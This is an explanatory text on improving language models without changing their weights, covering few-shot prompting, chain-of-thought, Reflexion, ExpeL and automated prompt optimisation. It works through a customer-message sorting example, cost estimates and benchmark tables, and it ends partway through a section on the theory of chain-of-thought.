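# Improving a language model without changing its weights: few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought, Reflexion and prompt optimisation

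## How text in the input changes a model whose weights stay fixed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A sampling step draws one token and adds it to the passage, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend only on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the text in the passage.

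Someone who wants better answers from a language model can change its weights or its input. Changing the weights for a particular task is called fine-tuning, and around 2020 it was the usual approach, typically with thousands of labelled examples per task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, without updating any of them. They put a description of each task into the input, often with some solved examples.

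Many methods now work this way, ranging in effort from a person writing a few lines to a second model drafting and testing new wordings over hundreds or thousands of runs. They appeal partly because they don't require access to the weights. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ExpeL* that companies offered leading models such as GPT-4 mainly through an online interface and kept the weights private, which leaves users the text to change. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) add in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* that a handful of experiences can be enough to start from, and that the accumulated lessons are in plain language that anyone can inspect.

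### One set of weights, many policies

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from scores, a policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. A language model fits that description if its outputs count as the actions. Write $x$ for the task input, such as a customer's email, and $y$ for the output. Write $p$ for the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives besides the current task input: instructions, solved examples, stored notes. A model with weights $\theta$ then defines the policy

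$$\pi_\theta(y \mid p, x) = \prod_t q_\theta(y_t \mid p, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the output and $q_\theta$ is the network's distribution over the next token.

The prompt appears in every factor of that product. Adding a line to $p$ can shift the probabilities for the first output token, and it can affect each later token both directly and through changes in the tokens before it. Different prompts therefore give different policies, even though $\theta$ stays the same. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes $\pi_p$ for the policy that a fixed generator follows under prompt $p$.

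The input changes the network's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a passage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that self-attention compares each token with the tokens before it, weighs them, and mixes their information into the current computation. A prompt placed before the email is therefore available to the computation at every token of the email and the answer. This effect is commonly called in-context learning. A later call without the prompt starts from exactly the model that training produced.

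### The score to maximise

Calling one prompt better than another requires a metric, a function $\mu(x, y)$ that scores an output, usually between 0 and 1. The quality of a prompt is its expected score over the tasks it will meet:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, x)}\big[\mu(x, y)\big].$$

$J(p)$ is the average score the model would get under prompt $p$ if it answered endlessly many tasks drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use the same $J(p)$ in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* for systems that act through tools.

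A prompt change can raise the average score while lowering accuracy on the most common inputs. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 70% of the emails at a support desk are routine and 30% are emergencies, and that the model labels 90% of the routine ones and 50% of the emergencies correctly. Then $J = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$. Adding a rule that any leak is urgent raises accuracy on emergencies to 90%, but the model now marks dripping taps as urgent too, and accuracy on routine emails falls to 80%. The new score is $0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83$, so the rule counts as an improvement even though the model is less accurate on routine emails, which are the majority.

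Training the weights has the same kind of objective. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the goal is also to maximise expected reward, but by adjusting the weights $\theta$. That paper, like many others, uses "prompt" to mean the whole input, which often causes confusion. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts both kinds of optimisation in one formula, with prompts and weights as two sets of adjustable parameters. The GEPA method adjusts only the prompts, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it is compared with, adjusts only the weights.

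Weights are real numbers, so a trainer can change each one slightly, using gradients to find the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Text can't be adjusted this way because it is made of whole tokens. Wahi notes that a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are still about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since one added line can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition can hardly change it at all. Someone improving a prompt therefore has to guess and test, or read the failures and work out what to write.

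A prompt can bring out only behaviour that the existing weights make reasonably likely after some input text, so there may be no room for improvement on a given task.

### Measuring a prompt with a limited number of runs

We can only estimate $J(p)$ from samples, because computing it exactly would take every possible email and every possible answer. DSPy's *Tutorial* on sorting customer messages, written for a software library that builds programs out of language model calls, gives a small example. It uses 200 messages to a company that cleans and maintains buildings. For each message, the system must give the urgency (low, medium or high), the sentiment, and whichever of ten categories apply. In one message, a researcher named Alex Turner praises the service, asks for cleaning on Tuesdays and Fridays, mentions trouble with the online portal, and looks forward to a response. The correct answer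 is low urgency, neutral sentiment and a single category, cleaning schedules.

A rollout is one run of the system on one message, together with its score. A trajectory is the full text record of that run, made up of the reasoning, any actions, any tool outputs, and the answer. For message sorting, the trajectory is short. If the system were an agent that changed Turner's booking itself, the trajectory would include every step. Shalev and colleagues accordingly define a trajectory as a sequence of actions and observations, $(a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$.

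The tutorial's metric averages three parts: 1 or 0 for urgency, 1 or 0 for sentiment, and the fraction of the ten categories that the system correctly included or left out. If the system wrongly rates the urgency of Turner's message as medium, gets the sentiment right, and adds one category that does not apply, the score is $(0 + 1 + 0.9)/3 \approx 0.63$.

Unlike that number, textual feedback shows where the mistakes lie, because it explains in words why an output got its score. In the tutorial, a few lines of code produce this feedback by naming the wrong label and the right one. Agrawal and colleagues observe that many metrics already generate such text, such as compiler error messages, but discard it and keep only the score.

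Finally, the tutorial splits the data into 66 training messages, 66 validation messages and 68 test messages. The person or program writing the prompt may study the training messages in full. The validation set is for choosing between candidate prompts, and under the rules that Agrawal and colleagues follow, an optimiser may see the validation scores but not the validation messages. The test set gives the final score of the chosen prompt.

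The last two need to be separate because scores are noisy. The average score over $n$ validation tasks estimates $J(p)$, and Singh and colleagues give the variance of this estimate as $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score from one rollout to the next. If the metric gives only 1 or 0 and a prompt's true average is 0.75, then $\sigma^2 = 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$, and the estimate from 66 messages has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Two equally good prompts can easily score that far apart, although the gap shrinks somewhat because both are scored on the same messages. The top scorer among twenty candidates will tend to be partly lucky, so its validation score will on average be too high, and scoring it on fresh messages removes this bias.

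### Four kinds of text for the same message

The tutorial starts with a one-line instruction, "Read the provided message and determine the urgency." This is zero-shot prompting, an instruction with no solved examples. The model might answer "medium" for Turner's message because it treats the closing line as pressure to act. Methods for correcting this error differ in the text they produce, when they produce it, and how long it stays in use.

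The first option is for a person to write a better prompt once and leave it in place. In few-shot prompting the writer adds demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt:

> Give the urgency of the message as low, medium or high. Message: "Water is coming through the ceiling of the server room." Urgency: high. Message: "Which cleaning products do you use? I look forward to your reply." Urgency: low.

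Chain-of-thought prompting, in the form that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced, puts intermediate steps between the question and the answer of each demonstration:

> Message: "Which cleaning products do you use? I look forward to your reply." The writer asks for information, reports no fault and names no deadline. Urgency: low.

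The model then tends to write out similar steps for the new message before giving a label. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes in-context examples, roughly, as changing the task and a chain of thought as changing the computation.

Reflexion, from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, writes its text after a failure. The system attempts a task, receives a signal that the attempt failed, and writes a note to itself, which joins the prompt for the next attempt at the same task:

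> I treated the polite closing line as a sign of urgency. The writer gives no deadline and reports no hazard, so I should not rate the request above low.

In the notation above, *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) expresses attempt $k$ of the loop as a draw from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid r_{1:k-1}, x)$, where $r_{1:k-1}$ are the notes from all earlier attempts. In practice, Shinn and colleagues usually keep only one to three notes so that the prompt fits within the model's input limit. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which uses Reflexion as a baseline, describes the notes as a buffer for each task, with no carry-over to other tasks.

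Message sorting is a poor fit for this method because, with three possible labels, a system told "wrong" twice can find the answer by elimination. Retrying makes more sense when a failure signal reveals little about the correct answer, as in writing a program or finding an object in a simulated house. There is also no single $p$ to score, since every task ends up with its own notes. Researchers count the tasks that the system solves within a given number of attempts, which is a different quantity from $J(p)$.

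ExpeL keeps what Reflexion discards. The system first works through a set of training tasks, with retries, and stores its trajectories. A model then compares failures with successes and distils general lessons from them. On a new task the system gets one attempt, and its prompt contains the whole list of lessons plus the stored successes most similar to the task at hand. For the support desk, the list might include this:

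> Courtesies at the end of a message do not show urgency. Look for a deadline, a hazard or a service that has stopped working.

The last kind of method tests many candidate prompts to find one that can be reused. In *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a language model produces variants of existing prompts, and the variants that score higher on batches of training examples replace the others. In GEPA, a model reads the trajectories and textual feedback from a few training tasks and writes a revised instruction. With either method, a person can copy the winning prompt and use it for every later message.

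The tutorial uses GEPA to improve the prompt of a small target model, GPT-4.1 nano, with GPT-5 as the optimiser model that writes the revisions. GPT-5's first draft turned the one-line urgency instruction into a long guide with criteria for safety, disruption, deadlines and tone, including a rule that a phrase like "prompt response" is a polite closing and doesn't prove high urgency. GEPA rejected the draft because it did not raise the score on the three sampled messages.

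| Kind of method | What goes into the prompt | When the writing happens | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, chain-of-thought | Instructions and demonstrations from a person | Before use | Until someone edits it |
| Reflexion | The model's notes on its own failures | Between attempts at one task | Until that task ends |
| ExpeL | General lessons and similar solved tasks | The lessons during training tasks; the choice of solved tasks at each new task | Across new tasks |
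| Promptbreeder, GEPA | An instruction (in Promptbreeder sometimes demonstrations too) that won a search | During a search before use | Across new tasks |

The longer a piece of text stays in use, the further a mistake in it can spread. Wahi observes that a misleading explanation inside one refinement loop may spoil one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers. But people can read a shared prompt, compare versions and go back to an earlier one.

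The rows overlap. ExpeL gathers its training experience with Reflexion. Shalev and colleagues freeze the model that performs the tasks, but train the weights of a second model that writes its prompts. "Fixed weights" therefore describes only the model that performs the tasks.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, also keep the model frozen, but they put a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors, before the input. These vectors generally don't correspond to readable words. Learning them requires gradients computed through the model, whereas the methods in the table use ordinary text and can work from the model's outputs alone.

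## Choosing worked examples: few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting needs only a handful of solved examples, so it is a natural next step when a plain instruction falls short. The usual prompt gives the instruction, then the demonstrations, then the new input, all in the same format. For the support desk, the prompt would end with the new message and the word "Urgency:", which makes a label the most likely next token. Every call must include the demonstrations.

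Brown and colleagues made few-shot prompting popular. They used "one-shot" for an instruction with a single demonstration and "few-shot" for as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, it scored 64.3% with no demonstrations (zero-shot), 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot often grew with the size of the model, which suggested that larger models would make better use of examples. But GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. Later models have also been trained extensively to follow instructions, and they benefit from demonstrations much less consistently.

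### Why examples change the answer

One account treats demonstrations as evidence about which task the writer has in mind. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents have a consistent underlying "concept". A short biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept $z$ from what it has read so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

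$$\Pr(y \mid p, x) = \sum_z \Pr(y \mid z, p, x)\,\Pr(z \mid p, x).$$

Each demonstration raises the probability a model gives to the concepts that predict it well. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a support desk uses "urgent" to mean that there is a risk of damage. The model gives this meaning a probability of 10%, and gives 90% to another meaning, that the writer is pressing hard for a reply. If each demonstration is five times as likely under the desk's meaning, the probability of that meaning rises to 36% after one demonstration, 74% after two and 93% after three. A demonstration that fits both meanings equally well leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the useful demonstrations are those that a plausible misreading would label wrongly.

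Xie and colleagues proved their result for an artificial distribution of documents and tested it on a small synthetic dataset. Networks trained on that dataset reproduced some oddities of real language models, including sensitivity to the order of examples and cases where zero-shot prompting did better than few-shot. Real models don't follow the theory exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study which found that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

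Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, extended the Bayesian account to instructions and measured an instruction's value as a number of demonstrations. In their artificial setting, the task is a hidden list of $d$ numbers. Each demonstration gives noisy information about them, and the description gives an estimate of each number with precision $c$ (one over the variance). The prediction error is $d/c$ with the description alone and about $d/(t-d-1)$ with $t$ demonstrations alone, so the errors are equal at $t = c + d + 1$. With $d = 5$ and $c = 100$, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that it describes some other task, its value drops to 4.7 demonstrations. After 100 demonstrations, its value rises to 83.5, because by then they have shown whether the description applies.

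Nguyen and colleagues then gave problems of this kind to pretrained language models. All the models made far too little use of a highly specific description when they answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal with reasoning switched on. This may partly explain why demonstrations matter less for reasoning models, which can get more out of the instruction.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a different account, which looks for the parts of the network that let it learn from examples in the prompt. It studies attention heads, the units that pick out which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head uses this to find where the current token occurred before, and raises the probability of whatever came next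 there. After "Urgency: low" and a later "Urgency:", this makes "low" more likely.

Exact copying wouldn't classify a new message, so the induction-head account needs a looser version in which similar passages count as matches. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning in small models, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, not by accuracy on a task with demonstrations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test on pretrained language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. With every induction head disabled, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion models predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and the 3 billion model got much worse. Disabling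 the same number of other heads had little effect.

A third proposal is that the network fits a small model to the demonstrations as it reads them. Take demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ made of numbers and a linear rule $y = w \cdot x$, with $w$ starting at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the prediction for a new input is

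$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This is a sum of the example answers weighted by how similar each example is to the new input, which a simplified attention layer can compute directly. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), trained small transformers on simple regression tasks and found that the networks had learned this construction. According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues supports a similar conclusion, also from random linear regression problems. The algorithm is disputed even in this setting. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the networks learn a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. None of these experiments shows that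 a large language model uses such an algorithm when it reads customer messages.

The three accounts are compatible, since inferring the task is what a good predictor would do, and induction heads or gradient-like steps are possible ways of doing it. The copying account is the most directly useful to a prompt writer, because it suggests that the model will copy labels from the demonstrations into its answers.

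### Labels, format and order

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification tasks fell only slightly. Dwivedi and Soni, in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), take this as a sign that demonstrations mainly convey the format and the kind of input to expect. When they had Llama 3.1 8B sort 200 news articles into four topics, its macro F1, a score that averages performance over the topics, rose from 0.525 with no demonstrations to 0.865 with one. A single article can't teach four topics, so the model probably knew them already and needed to see what an answer should look like.

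*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gives similar evidence from examples that include written reasoning. Multiple-choice examples about common sense helped considerably on multiple-choice maths problems but much less on maths problems with another type of answer.

Labels should be accurate, because a capable model may well copy the error in a mislabelled demonstration. In their 2023 paper *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that a positive review was labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings of the words. The largest models followed the reversed labels often enough to score below chance against the true ones.

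Demonstrations can also bias a model towards particular labels. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the demonstrations or close to the end. They measure the prompt's bias by replacing the new input with one that has no content, such as "N/A", and recording the probability of each label. Dividing the label probabilities for a real input by these values removes much of the bias.

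Suppose a support-desk prompt with "N/A" as the message gives probabilities of 0.5 for "high", 0.3 for "medium" and 0.2 for "low", and the same prompt with Alex Turner's message gives 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. The uncorrected answer is "high". Dividing the second set of probabilities by the first gives 0.8, 0.83 and 1.75, so the corrected answer is "low". This method requires the label probabilities, which not every provider offers. Without them, one can compare how often the model gives each label on the validation set with how often that label is the correct answer.

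Newer open models still show this bias. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five models of about 3 to 9 billion weights on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt had a single demonstration, its label significantly affected accuracy for most of the models, and examples in which the sentence did follow worked best.

The order of the examples also affects accuracy. Dwivedi and Soni cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so testing them all is impractical, but scoring five or ten random orders on the validation set is enough to show whether a prompt is sensitive to order.

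Label bias may also explain a strange result in Dwivedi and Soni's experiment. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.907 with no demonstrations, 0.757 with one, 0.635 with two, 0.715 with three and about 0.78 with five or eight. They suggest that a few examples led the model to reason about the examples instead of just giving a label. But there were four topics, so prompts with one, two or three demonstrations left some topics without an example, and the demonstrations always came in order of topic. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used one fixed pool of examples, and a different pool might have given different results.

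Scoring errors can also distort results. With five demonstrations, Dwivedi and Soni's first script failed to read a label in 76% of this model's answers, compared with 19.5% with none, and gave it a score of 0.256. A repaired script gave 0.785. They blame long-winded answers, but the first script as printed would have found the label in their sample answer, so the cause remains unclear. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen2.5-7B on school maths. With one demonstration, the model scored 3.0% when a rule was used to find answers in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when it was asked for the final number in a follow-up request. Anyone who sees a huge change after adding an example should read some of the raw outputs before trusting it.

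### How many examples, and at what price

More examples can help when they fit in the prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts very long inputs, hundreds and sometimes thousands of examples, and got better results than few-shot prompting on a wide range of tasks. With enough examples, the model could also override what it had learned in training, such as the usual meaning of a label.

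Many short examples may work better than a few long ones with the same total length. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) compared 64 examples of length 100 with 4 of length 1,600 on a DNA translation task. GPT-4.1 scored 36.94 with the short examples and 25.64 with the long ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 31.19 and 15.63.

Too many examples can also make a model worse. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) classified software requirements with several models and found that some got worse as more relevant examples were added. They then added examples gradually, balanced across the classes, and stopped at the best number for each model. Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on the same 200 articles and found that the best number ranged from zero to eight. Only Llama 3.1 8B had a statistically significant gain from examples.

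Prompt length grows linearly with the number of demonstrations, and so does the cost of input tokens. Suppose the support desk's instruction takes 50 tokens, a message 110, and a demonstration 120. A zero-shot call has 160 input tokens, and a call with eight demonstrations has $160 + 8 \times 120 = 1{,}120$, seven times as many. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million input tokens, 100,000 messages cost $8 with zero-shot prompting (16 million tokens) and $56 with eight demonstrations (112 million tokens).

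Many providers charge less for the start of a prompt when it repeats from call to call. If the repeated part costs a tenth of the normal price, putting the instruction and the eight demonstrations first cuts the $56 to about $11. Two hundred fixed demonstrations would add $1,200 at the full price or $120 at the reduced one.

Instead of using a fixed set, a program can retrieve the solved examples most similar to each message and put them into the prompt. To find them, it turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Five retrieved examples per message would cost $30 over the 100,000 messages, with no discount because the examples change every time.

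In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) compared these options under the same conditions. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at temperature 0 (always taking the most likely token) on six datasets with 200 test questions each. For each dataset, they prepared sets of 100, 200 and 300 solved examples and used each set in three ways: putting all of it into every prompt, retrieving the five most similar examples for each question, and using it to improve the instruction automatically.

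For the automatic improvement, GPT-4o-mini read its own wrong answers and proposed new instructions, for at most three rounds. Half the examples served to find errors and the other half to choose between versions. The three figures in each cell of the table are the accuracy in per cent with 100, 200 and 300 examples.

| Dataset | No examples | Five retrieved per question | All examples in every prompt | Instruction rewritten |
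|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 54.5 | 60.5 / 65.5 / 66.0 | 62.5 / 60.5 / 58.5 | 51.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 79.0 / 80.0 / 85.5 | 81.5 / 85.0 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 75.0 / 77.5 |
| Navigate (spatial logic) | 66.5 | 64.0 / 68.0 / 66.0 | 69.5 / 69.5 / 71.5 | 69.0 / 66.5 / 66.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 90.0 | 89.5 / 89.0 / 87.5 | 88.5 / 88.5 / 88.0 | 87.5 / 88.5 / 89.5 |
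| Social IQA (social situations) | 77.5 | 77.0 / 74.5 / 78.5 | 78.0 / 77.0 / 78.0 | 79.0 / 78.0 / 78.5 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 84.5 / 86.5 / 86.5 | 81.5 / 86.5 / 85.5 | 80.0 / 81.5 / 79.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 75.8 / 77.3 / 78.3 | 76.9 / 77.8 / 76.9 | 74.1 / 74.3 / 74.0 |

Krazius and colleagues used an exact McNemar test to check whether the best configuration on each dataset beat the runner-up. The test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two got right. They skipped fact checking, where three configurations tied for first. None of the eight comparisons was significant. The smallest p-value was 0.219, and after correction for multiple tests every p-value was 1.

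The runner-up was often the same technique with a different number of examples, so the tests don't address whether examples beat no examples. On elementary maths, the best retrieval set-up beat zero-shot by 11.5 points, or 23 questions out of 200. The sampling error of a difference between two such scores is about five points, so the gap is probably real, though picking the best of several configurations exaggerates it. On BoolQ, where the passage already contains the answer, nothing beat the plain instruction.

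With a pool of 200 examples, putting all of them in the prompt averaged 77.8%, and retrieving five averaged 77.3%. Retrieval used a fortieth of the demonstrations in each call, which matters to anyone paying by the token.

### Do reasoning models still need examples?

Reasoning models are trained with rewards for correct final answers and write out long working before they answer. Several tests since 2025 have found that demonstrations help them little. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gave GPT-5 pairs of research ideas to compare, with either no demonstrations or the same three for every pair. Adding the demonstrations changed accuracy from 57.65% to 57.89% at low reasoning effort, from 59.61% to 59.03% at medium, and from 61.10% to 60.41% at high.

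*TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four demonstrations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points on each of five text classification datasets when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Each gain is small enough to be noise, but all five were positive. Under the same conditions, the much smaller Qwen3-8B gained 12.6 points at detecting irony in tweets and lost 3.0 at sorting questions by type.

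Examples can lower a model's accuracy on hard problems. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a bank of 114,000 and added them to the prompt with good worked solutions. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. With one demonstration it fell by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA, and with three it fell by up to 35% on AIME and 4 to 8% on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its figures are approximate.

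Wang and colleagues identified two causes. The models copied steps from demonstrations worded like the question, even when the underlying problem was different, and they failed to use a demonstration's method when it would have helped. In one case the demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18, and the model imposed the same sums on a question about divisibility by 22. Retrieval by similarity makes this copying more likely because it selects the examples that look most like the question.

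The result also fits poorly with the idea that in-context learning resembles further training. Some of these models had learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the demonstrations, so more of the same material should not have made them worse.

Examples may cause trouble partly because they impose a way of working. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, for a model trained only to continue text, longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised the score on a standard maths test. On harder problems, demonstrations could restrict how long the model reasoned, so its developers left the demonstrations out.

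On the school maths dataset GSM8K, Pushkin and colleagues found that the effect of solved examples varied with a model's training. Mathstral, a 2024 model that Mistral trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% with the bare question and at most 74.2% with one to sixteen solved examples from the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model also from 2024, rose from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tried better examples, with solutions written by stronger models, and found little or no gain over zero-shot prompting.

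Current models can still learn from examples that supply something they lack. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models predict positions on a graph whose nodes were labelled with fruit names, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, a larger improvement than it could have got just by ruling out wrong answers. Switching reasoning off is common in high-volume work such as sorting messages, where long reasoning would cost more than the examples.

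For the support desk, a sensible first step is to write its rule into the instruction ("urgent means a hazard or a service that has stopped") and see which validation messages the model still mislabels. Demonstrations that cover every label are worth adding for the cases the rule doesn't settle, and their order can be shuffled a few times to check that the score stays about the same.

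## Asking for intermediate steps: chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, either by showing it examples that include such steps or by simply asking for them. Many models now do this without being asked, so asking for it helps much less than it did in 2022.

### One problem, four prompts

A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue, so there are 4 blue golf balls. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al.) reports GPT-3's answers to this problem under four prompts.

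Given only the question of how many of 16 balls are blue golf balls, if half the balls are golf balls and half the golf balls are blue, GPT-3 answered 8, the number of golf balls. It gave the same wrong answer when the prompt also included an example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, followed only by "The answer is 11". Wei and colleagues had written a version of this example that showed the working: Roger starts with 5, the cans add 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With that version in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote that 16 / 2 = 8 balls are golf balls and 8 / 2 = 4 of those are blue, and answered 4.

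The fourth prompt contained no example. Kojima and colleagues began the answer with "Let's think step by step", and GPT-3 then did the same two halvings. This kind of reasoning can end in any format, so their method calls the model a second time, with the reasoning in the input and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" at the end.

The table gives their results, as the percentage of correct answers, for text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Both datasets contain school maths problems, and GSM8K is the harder one.

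| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 17.9% on GSM8K when the eight examples in its prompt left out the working and 56.9% when they included it. The best earlier result, 55%, used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 7,500 problems, along with a second model trained to check its answers.

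Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold has since dropped, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the drop partly to developers fine-tuning their models for chain of thought. Pushkin and colleagues point out that modern instruction-tuned models are trained on many step-by-step examples and write out steps even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

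### Why writing the steps down helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has 40 layers, an immediate answer uses 40 layers in sequence. But each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so writing 30 tokens of intermediate steps first allows a sequence of up to 31 × 40 = 1,240 layers. Results from the top layer in one pass can reach the bottom layer in the next only through the written token, so the choice of tokens matters.

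Wei and colleagues checked this with altered demonstrations. In one version, the models wrote a dot for each character in the equation that solved the problem, then gave the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, so extra tokens alone didn't help. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the model uses the steps to reach its answer and that they do more than call up relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where it is difficult to turn the story into an equation.

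There is also a mathematical theory of what the written steps add. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results on transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models. The usual assumptions are that the numbers of layers and attention heads stay fixed as the input length $n$ grows, and that the network calculates with about $\log n$ bits of precision. *Let Me Think!* (2025) sets out a result that, under these assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of logic gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$ and some gates output the majority of their inputs. Because the number of layers is fixed, such circuits can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence.

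Suppose a model must find the final order of five cups after a list of $n$ rearrangements. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs halves the list in each round, so this takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, and a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers of fixed depth can solve this kind of problem only with written steps. The proof relies on the standard assumption in complexity theory that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$. Written steps make the problem easy because the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, and it needs only the latest order and the next rearrangement to continue.

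The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that about $\log n$ steps still leave it inside TC⁰. Widening the network or padding the input with extra tokens also leaves it there, which fits the failure of the dots. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that with a number of steps proportional to $n$, a transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with fixed memory can check in one pass. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in $n$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

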